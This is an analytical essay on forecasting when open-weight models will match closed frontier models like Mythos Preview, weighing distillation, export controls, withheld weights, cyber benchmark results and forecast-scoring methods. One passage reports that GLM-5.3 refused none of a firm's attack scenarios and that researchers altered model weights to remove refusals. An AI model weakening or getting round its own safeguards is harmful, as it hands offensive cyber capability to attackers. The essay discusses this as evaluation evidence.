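Followers learn much from what leaders publish. Before OpenAI released o1-preview, it had published a paper on rewarding individual steps in a model's reasoning, and by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing on how models could use more computation when answering. According to Cloutier and colleagues, rivals identify the key advances in a new model, work out how the leader made them, and replicate them. If leaders publish less, catching up will take longer, and forecasts based on past lags will predict it too early.

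The length of the next lag also depends on the kind of training involved. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from post-training, the further training that teaches a finished base model particular skills. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2, yet the score on ExploitBench more than doubled. When a closed model's advantage comes from post-training, followers don't have to train a larger base model first. A forecast based on lags from slower advances can then put the catch-up date too late.

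Followers can also distill a leading model, either by training on its answers or by using it to grade their own model's work. Anthropic has repeatedly said that it traced large-scale attempts to Chinese laboratories, but scaling01 notes that outsiders don't know how much the laboratories gained. Distillation requires access to the leading model, and access became harder to get in 2026, beginning with the restricted release of Mythos Preview. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that in June the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to citizens, and that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. On 23 June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was still debating how best to release the two models.

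Restricting access should lengthen the lag. If losing access to the leader's answers slowed open-weight models from 10 points a year to 8, they would take 12 months to close an 8-point gap instead of 9.6, and a forecast that ignored the change would be 2.4 months too early. The effect takes time to appear, though. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the June restrictions, too soon for the restrictions to have affected it.

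scaling01 suggests a way to check how much distillation matters. Closed models often refuse cyber and biology requests, so a follower that relies on their answers should be weaker in those subjects. GLM-5.2's poor showing on AISI's simulated networks fits this prediction. But CAISI judged the same model closer to the frontier in cyber capability than overall, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts, and Z.ai then improved GLM-5.3's cyber skills through direct practice. Distillation probably helps, but these results give no reason to think that restricting access would stop open-weight cyber progress.

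Computing power also limits followers, and American laboratories have more of it. scaling01 repeats a rumour that Mythos has 10 trillion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. If a leap comes mainly from size, export controls on chips will lengthen the lag, and forecasts based on earlier lags will put catch-up too early. But GLM-5.3, with only 753 billion parameters, came close to Mythos Preview on at least one test, the number of completed browser exploits.

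Followers can also get more out of the chips they have. scaling01 ranks Kimi K3 with Fable 5 as the best models at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, which lets developers run more experiments on the same chips. Chinese developers are also reducing their dependence on American hardware. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai documented how to run the model on Huawei's Ascend chips from the day it published the weights. That helps people use a finished model, but it doesn't show that Z.ai could have trained it without Nvidia chips. Looser export controls or better Chinese chips would shorten the lag, so forecasts based on older lags would predict catch-up too late.

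### Withheld weights, laws and slowdowns

A developer can match the closed frontier and still withhold its model's weights. In August 2026, Z.ai at first held back the weights of GLM-5.3 and let only selected security partners use the model. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* dates the release of the weights to 28 August, and noze dates it to 25 August, so the hold lengthened the lag by two weeks at most.

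A temporary hold delays the catch-up date by the length of the hold, but a permanent one could delay it much longer. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's approach with that of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most cyber-capable models. If Z.ai adopted such a rule for its next model, the catch-up date would depend on the next-best open-weight developer. In Z.ai's own table, the next-best open-weight model on ExploitBench, Kimi K3, scores 22 points below GLM-5.3. A forecaster who assumed that Z.ai would always publish its weights could then predict catch-up many months too early.

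The licence for GLM-5.3 adds little delay. It copies the permissive MIT licence almost word for word and adds one condition. A business that hosts models for others and has revenue above $10 billion over any twelve months must pass a Z.ai security review before using the model commercially. Customers of the largest cloud companies may have to wait for that review, but anyone else can run the model immediately. Z.ai released the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash under the plain MIT licence, and by 2 September people had downloaded it almost five times as often as the full model.

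Safeguards in the weights don't delay a determined user much either. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks, but it refused none of Irregular's attack scenarios. Kumari describes how Anthropic's researchers altered the weights so that the model refused less but could still do most of its normal work. Removing the capability itself, for example by leaving exploit code out of the training data, would be harder to undo. This would lengthen the lag for cyber attacks but barely change the lag on a general index, so a cyber forecast based on the general lag would be too early.

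Governments could also interrupt the releases. In August 2026, Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open-weight models. More than a hundred companies had signed a letter supporting such models, but Astral Codex Ten expects governments to ban them in a panic after the first serious AI-assisted attack. A ban in the country where the leading developers work would make catch-up happen later than forecast. An American ban would have less effect on models from China, because people elsewhere could still download them and criminals could ignore the law. The threat of a ban might shorten a lag if developers hurried to publish before it took effect.

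Slowdowns by the leading laboratories can move the catch-up date in either direction. By August 2026, some American companies were delaying releases over security risks, and scaling01 thinks Kimi K3 looked close to the frontier partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models. Holding back a finished model shortens the lag between releases, because followers keep working in the meantime. A forecaster who takes a lag from the years of faster releases and adds it to the delayed release date will predict a catch-up date that is too late.

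Cloutier and colleagues doubt that longer safety testing explains the recent short lags. OpenAI released GPT-4 218 days after finishing its training. Even if Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, Anthropic waited only 114 days before releasing Fable 5. A shorter wait makes the measured lag longer, so this change alone would have added more than three months.

Slower research has a different effect from delayed releases. Suppose the gap is 8 points, open-weight models gain 10 points a year, and closed models slow from 15 points a year to 5. After a year, the gap is 3 points, and open-weight models need 3.6 more months to reach the level closed models have reached by then. But because closed models improved slowly, they passed the current open-weight level 7.2 months ago. The backward lag has risen from 6.4 months to 7.2 even though the gap has shrunk by more than half, and a forecaster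 who used it would predict a catch-up date 3.6 months too late.

A slowdown by a developer can't shorten the time followers need to match a closed model it has already released, such as Mythos Preview, because the score to match is fixed. It may lengthen that time if followers have fewer new methods and answers to learn from. A forecaster should therefore note whether the closed model came out before or after the slowdown. A forecast based on past lags would be too early for a model released before the slowdown and too late for one released after it.

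## How have dated forecasts fared, and how can the errors be combined?

By early December 2026, one published forecast of open-weight catch-up could be checked, and it was wrong by about three months. Others have weeks or years left to run. The forecasts are hard to compare because each forecaster named a different event.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Epoch AI found in 2024 that open-weight models trailed by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and expected the gap to close rapidly. By July 2025 Özcan and colleagues saw mixed signals, because DeepSeek had closed the gap but Meta's Llama 4 had disappointed. Epoch AI's later averages, about 3 months in October 2025 and 4 months in May 2026, suggest that the lag did shrink as expected but then stopped falling. The comparison is loose, because the 2024 range covers separate tasks and the later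 figures are averages on the ECI. Applied to Mythos Preview, the 2024 range would have put the catch-up date between 7 September 2026 and 7 February 2028.

### Forecasts of four different events

The forecast that has come due dates from around June 2026, when Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, plotted the backward lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and fitted a straight line, which reached zero on about 3 December 2026. Dborin, a founder of Doubleword, didn't trust the result and repeated the calculation on all 18 metrics available from Artificial Analysis. The average lag across them was almost flat, at just under 5 months. The lag on coding had dropped from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of the other metrics had grown moderately.

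By Raschka's count, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on 3 December. He used a different index from the same firm, so this isn't an exact test, but the falling line missed by about three months and the flat average by about two. There were already reasons to doubt the falling line in June. It continues below zero, which implies that from 4 December open-weight models reach new scores before any closed model does. Another June post, *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, redrew a similar plot with ECI scores, and the new plot didn't show the recent collapse in the lag.

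In April 2026, the website Citizen Hacker gave an 85% probability of "full parity" with Mythos Preview before the end of the year. Parity means reaching that model's scores on three benchmarks: 94.5% on GPQA Diamond, 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro and 83.1% on CyberGym. Just before stating this probability, the site cites a fall in the lag on SWE-bench Verified, from 440 days at a threshold of 49% to 106 days at 80%. It tracks seven thresholds in all, up to 94%.

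Citizen Hacker calculates the 85% separately from that trend. It fits a growth curve to the record scores on each of the three benchmarks, with only five or six models per curve, and resamples the data 1,000 times. The probability for each benchmark is the share of resamples in which the curve reaches the Mythos Preview score by 31 December. Multiplying the three probabilities gives the 85%.

Multiplying the three probabilities is correct only if the outcomes are independent. Strong models tend to do well on all three benchmarks, so multiplying probably makes the result too low. If the three probabilities were equal, each would be about 95%, and if the three benchmarks also always rose together, the combined probability would be about 95% too. But five or six data points are too few to justify 95% for any single benchmark.

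The site's own figures also imply a date after its deadline. The best open-weight model was 6.1 points short on GPQA Diamond, and the gap was closing by about 2 points a quarter. At that pace, it would close nine months later, in January 2027. The site's projection is probably earlier because it counts every model without restricted access, including closed models that anyone can pay to use. One of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was only 0.2 points short. Yet Citizen Hacker's *When does the capability Anthropic refused to release become available to everyone?* defines the headline date as the day an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview on all three benchmarks.

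If closed models count, the forecast has very likely come true, because Anthropic itself publicly released Fable 5, which the trade publication SC Media calls a "Mythos-tier" model. If only open-weight models count, there is a clear match on only one of the three benchmarks, CyberGym, with four weeks left. The forecast's Brier score will be 0.02 if the answer is yes and 0.72 if it is no, so whether closed models count matters more than any detail of the curve fitting.

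Anthropic gave no date when it announced Mythos Preview, but by July, according to SC Media, it expected many other companies to develop Mythos-class models within six to 12 months. Counted from the announcement, that window runs from 7 October 2026 to 7 April 2027. The forecast covers companies that have such a model, whether or not they publish the weights, so OpenAI counts because GPT-5.6 beat Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Whether other companies count depends on which of their claims one accepts. The founder of the Chinese company 360 Security Technology called its multi-agent system "China's version of Mythos", and Japan's Sakana AI claimed that Fugu Ultra, which coordinates several models, is level with Mythos Preview. Without a definition of "many" or "Mythos-class", it may never be clear whether the forecast came true.

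In *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, Pateder asks when a model as good as Fable 5 will run on an ordinary MacBook Air. Pateder draws separate trend lines for frontier models, the best open-weight models, which are about 4 months behind the frontier, and models small enough for a laptop. Pateder assumes that laptops don't improve, which tends to make the forecast date too late. The forecast covers only benchmark scores, and Pateder expects equal performance on real work to take another 6 to 12 months.

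Pateder's date looks late compared with an August 2025 finding by Epoch AI that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier models within a year. At that pace, one of these small models would match Fable 5 by June 2027. Both could be right, because a top gaming card is much more powerful than the $1,000 laptop in Pateder's forecast. Nobody will be able to score that forecast for years.

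### Has an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview?

Catch-up has happened on some tests, with dates ranging from June to November 2026, but there is still no sign of it on the broadest cyber measures.

| Test | Open-weight model | Date of match | Months after 7 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 2.3 |
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | GLM-5.3 | 28 August | 4.7 |
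| Browser exploits completed in Anthropic's own test | GLM-5.3 | 28 August, allowing for chance | 4.7 |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Probably by 4 November | 6.9 |
| Cyber ECI | None by 16 October | Unknown | More than 6.3 |
| Whole attack on a simulated network | None shown | Unknown | Unknown |

The evidence that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview on CyberGym is Z.ai's own score of 84.5%, reported by Axios. Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, so GLM-5.3 leads by about 21 of 1,507 tasks. On ExploitBench, Z.ai's score for GLM-5.3 is about three points below CAISI's score for Mythos Preview. However, Z.ai's score for the older GLM-5.2 was three points higher than CAISI's in July, so the real gap may be closer to six points.

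The match on the general index is an inference from Raschka's finding that Kimi K3.1 Pro is level with Fable 5.1, a later version of the model that SC Media places in the Mythos tier. The match is weak evidence about hacking ability, because Moonshot scaled down Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive abilities before releasing it.

The reference result for whole attacks comes from AISI. Mythos Preview took over a 32-step simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. Kimi K3 later did so in 1 of 10. If the two models were equally capable, chance alone would give Mythos Preview a lead at least this large about 30% of the time. But they probably aren't equally capable, because Kimi K3's average run ended much earlier than those of the strongest American models.

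Some people announced a match much earlier. In the spring, The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* described two studies in which small open models reproduced most of the vulnerability analyses that Anthropic had showcased. Reproducing the analysis of a known flaw is easier than finding the flaw. On 1 July, Sivesind (2026) declared in *Alert* that GLM-5.2 had "just matched Mythos on bug-finding", citing tests by the security firm Semgrep and reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

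Semgrep's test was narrower than that headline, covering only one class of flaw, in which an application fails to check whether a user may see a particular record. With a bare prompt, GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that rewards finding real flaws and penalises false alarms. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, running versions of Opus, scored 37% at best, but Opus 4.8 scored 53% in Semgrep's own harness. Semgrep cautioned that it had made one run on one dataset. Its chief technology officer, Drew Dennison, told SC Media that Mythos Preview's important skill was turning a suspected flaw into a working exploit, and that "nothing open-weight is close to that". Government evaluators also disagreed with the headline. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put it level with Opus 4.6 at best.

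The release of GLM-5.3 made Dennison's verdict out of date within two months. The tests published since then are encouraging for open-weight models, but hardly any of them included Mythos Preview, so they don't settle whether GLM-5.3 or any other model has matched it.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports a comparison by the Israeli firm A Security, which built new web applications so that no model could have trained on them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted vulnerabilities per run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, a difference of one vulnerability out of the 14 in each application. Both matched or beat all five closed models, which came from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The comparison included no Anthropic models.

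When the evaluation company Vals used harder tasks, closed models kept a lead. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that a restricted version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol met 81% of the objectives in two simulated company networks, while a DeepSeek model met 73%. When the attacker had to break into one company to reach another, GPT-6 Sol met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek met 21. DeepSeek cost $2 to $3 per attempt and GPT-6 Sol $17 to $46, so an attacker could afford several DeepSeek attempts for the price of one with GPT-6 Sol. GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models in Irregular's 13 attack scenarios, and AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed three of them at least once.

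GLM-5.3's break-ins to Firefox are also weaker evidence that it matches Mythos Preview than they first appear. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart explain that GLM-5.3 worked backwards from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. A published fix shows an attacker where to look, whereas Mythos Preview became famous for finding flaws that nobody had reported.

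Of the dates in the running example, 7 August came closest on the two cyber tests where GLM-5.3 caught up, but it was still three weeks too early. The only lag published by the day of Anthropic's announcement, 3 months, gave 7 July, which was seven weeks too early on those tests and more than three months too early on the Cyber ECI. On the general index, the best date was 7 November, three days after Kimi K3.1 Pro was released. That was partly luck, since the lag used to calculate it came from a cyber index. One model's catch-up can't show which lag is best in general.

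The dates from private benchmarks, 7 December 2026 to 7 February 2027, could still prove right for the Cyber ECI or for whole attacks. They could also be too early, because Chinese developers have changed what they release. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without weights and that Tencent removed cyber functions from its Hy4 model before release. In October, China's Ministry of Commerce had proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Models that it deems "world-leading" could also face restrictions abroad. If the ban takes effect, a Chinese company could fully match Mythos Preview without ever publishing the weights.

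### How should such a question be resolved?

Forecasting sites have to define their terms before they can score forecasts. In Metaculus' *How many months ahead of the rest of the world* (2025), forecasters predict how big a lead the United States will have on several AI benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Only 11 people had made forecasts. The question divides models by country, so Amazon's open-weight Ergo counts for the American side and a closed Qwen model counts for the rest of the world. Someone who predicted the open-weight lag accurately could therefore still get this question wrong.

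Asking about a single day also makes the answer sensitive to one release. Suppose the lead is measured as a backward lag on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best foreign model. If nothing changes, the lead on 1 January will be 122 days, or 4.0 months. If a Chinese company releases a model on 31 December that matches Claude Fable 5.2, the lead will be 53 days, or 1.7 months, because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The average lead over the preceding quarter would be steadier.

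Metaculus plans to resolve the question on 1 June 2027, which allows five months for late test results. But people can enter forecasts until 28 February, two months after the date the question covers. A fair comparison would score only forecasts made by the same date.

Even a precise forecasting question can be hard to score. In a survey that Epoch AI analysed with two partner groups, 421 people predicted how AI would progress during 2025. Their median forecast for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, was 60%. The outcome was first published as 66.3% and later corrected to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems, the outcome came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and other models might have scored higher if anyone had tested them. A question about persuasion risk had no answer because OpenAI had dropped that category from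 its safety framework.

The survey also shows that people can be much better at forecasting benchmark scores than AI's consequences. The median forecasts were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, but 20 points too low on the cyber benchmark Cybench. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

A forecasting question about Mythos Preview should specify the benchmark, its version, the score to reach and the evaluator whose result counts. It should also require downloadable weights, set a deadline for late results, and include a fallback in case the evaluator stops testing or the benchmark is retired. With a cut-off added for the evaluator's report, a suitable wording would be "An independent evaluator reports that an open-weight model, with its weights public by 31 March 2027, has an estimated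 Cyber ECI at least equal to Mythos Preview's in the same edition".

### From one date to a distribution

A forecaster who recognises all the errors in a lag still has to turn them into one forecast. The simplest way is to replace the single lag with a distribution. Assume that the lag is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a normal curve, with a median of 6 months and a log standard deviation of 0.5. These numbers are only an illustration. To find the middle 80% of such a distribution, divide and multiply the median by e^(1.28 × 0.5), which is 1.9:

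6 ÷ 1.9 = 3.2 months

6 × 1.9 = 11.4 months

Counting from 7 April 2026, the forecast range for a match runs from mid-July 2026 to mid-March 2027, with a median of 7 October 2026 and a 78% chance of a match by 31 December. On the Cyber ECI, the gap was still open on 16 October, 6.3 months after the starting date, so the forecaster has to discard every shorter lag. The median then moves to late December, and the chance of a match by the end of the year drops to 52%.

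To include the separate errors, the forecaster can run a simulation:

1. Draw a start date. For Mythos Preview nearly every draw can be 7 April, as long as the lags also run from public announcement or release.

2. Draw a lag, L. This can come from a fitted distribution or from the list of past releases, with each release drawn as a whole.

3. Draw a factor A for the difference between public and private benchmarks. It should often be close to 1, since nobody knows how much of that difference comes from inflated scores.

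4. Draw a factor R for the difference in speed between closed and open-weight models.

5. Calculate the start date plus L × A × R, and repeat the whole procedure 10,000 times.

6. Sort the resulting dates and report the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles.

With 10,000 repeats, the random error in an estimated probability is about half a percentage point. More repeats would make the result look more precise without correcting any errors in the assumptions.

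If all three quantities are lognormal, the result can be worked out by hand, which is a useful check on the program. Take L from the 12 ECI releases, with a median of 4.7 months and a log standard deviation of 0.41. Assume that A and R each have a median of 1.3 and a log standard deviation of 0.2, so that each will usually be between 1.0 and 1.7. The medians multiply and the squared log standard deviations add:

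median = 4.7 × 1.3 × 1.3 = 7.9 months

log standard deviation = √(0.41² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.5

The 80% range is 4.2 to 15 months. For Mythos Preview, this puts the median date in early December 2026 and the range from mid-August 2026 to early July 2027. About two thirds of the variance comes from L, the ordinary scatter between releases. Better estimates of the two corrections would move the median but do little to narrow the range.

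A and R shouldn't be drawn independently if they share a cause. For example, if public benchmarks overstate the ability of open-weight models by more each year, those models also appear to improve faster than they do, so high values of A and R should tend to occur together. With a correlation of 0.5 between their logarithms, the range widens slightly, to between 4.0 and 15.8 months.

The Chinese export proposal needs a different kind of term because it could prevent a match instead of delaying it. If there is a 20% chance that nobody publishes the weights of a sufficiently strong model within two years, a fifth of the draws have no match, the median of all the draws moves to mid-January 2027, and the 90th percentile has no date. A forecaster should report it that way, because leaving out the draws without a match would make the forecast date too early.

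### Correcting twice for the same fault

Each correction in the simulation makes sense by itself, but two of them may fix the same fault. For example, a lag of 9 months measured on private benchmarks already includes the 4-month difference between public and private ones. A forecaster who adds that difference again gets 13 months, which wrongly moves the forecast catch-up date for Mythos Preview from 7 January to 7 May 2027.

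Other overlaps are harder to see. Lags on the ECI have grown since early 2025, perhaps because open-weight models improve more slowly than closed ones. A forecaster who extrapolates that growth and also multiplies by R counts the slower progress twice. An exceptional model's lead over the trend is also counted twice if the forecaster measures how long open-weight models need to reach its actual score and then adds the lead. The distance to that score already includes it.

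All these mistakes make the forecast date too late, whereas an uncorrected forecast gives a date that is too early. Noting beside each correction which data it applies to, and what those data already include, helps prevent them. Where possible, it is better to use better data than to apply a correction. For example, a lag measured on private benchmarks by one evaluator needs neither A nor an allowance for mixed test settings.

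### Testing a method on the past

A backtest can test whether the corrections help. The forecaster picks a past date, hides everything published after it, makes a forecast and compares it with what happened. Repeating this for many dates shows whether the elaborate method beats a simple rule, such as always adding the same number of months.

The ECI scores from September 2026 allow a small example with three simple forecasting rules. The first adds the average lag of all earlier open-weight releases, counting each release once. The second adds only the lag of the latest release, and the third always adds six months.

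| Score, and first closed model to reach it | Average of earlier lags | Latest lag | Always six months | Actual lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147, o3, April 2025 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 6 | 9.4 |
| 150, GPT-5, August 2025 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 6 | 8.0 |
| 152, Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 4.2 | 6.7 | 6 | 6.9 |
| Average error | 4.3 | 3.3 | 2.1 | |

Every forecast in the table is too early. The six-month rule did best, but the comparison favors it because six months is easy to choose in hindsight. The average of earlier lags did worst because it still included the short lags of 2024. Three cases are too few to recommend a rule. They suggest only that a complicated method should outperform the six-month rule before anyone relies on it.

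The example also breaks the main condition of a backtest, which is to use the scores as published on the freeze date. Its scores come from an index that didn't exist in April 2025, and Epoch AI has since revised many of them. A forecaster working at the time would have had different scores and fewer tested models. Evaluators would make proper backtests much easier by keeping dated copies of their tables.

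A backtest should also score the range, because a method can get the median right and still give ranges that are far too narrow. One common measure for an 80% range takes the width of the range and adds ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Lower scores are better. For o3's lag of 9.4 months, the range from 3.2 to 11.4 months contains the outcome, so it scores its width, 8.2. A range of 4 to 6 months scores 2 + 10 × 3.4, or 36. Over many cases, this measure favours ranges that are as narrow as the evidence allows.

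Some closed models will still be unmatched when the forecaster scores the methods. Leaving them out would favour methods that predict short lags, just as averaging only completed lags biases the average downward. The forecaster can instead score each method on the probability it gave to a match within a fixed period, such as six months after the closed model's release, and include every closed model that is at least that old.
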